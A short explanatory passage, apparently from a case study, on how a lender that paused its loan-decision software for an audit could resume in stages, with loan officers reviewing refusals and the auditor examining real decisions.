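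The pause costs the lender money every day the audit continues. The lender could shorten the pause by resuming in stages, as Anthropic did. It might let the software handle a tenth of applications, which would limit the harm from any remaining fault to about €2,000 a day, and have loan officers review every refusal. This would also give the auditor real decisions to examine. If the lender kept no record of its old refusals, she could examine only these new cases and invented applications, and resuming fully would take longer.
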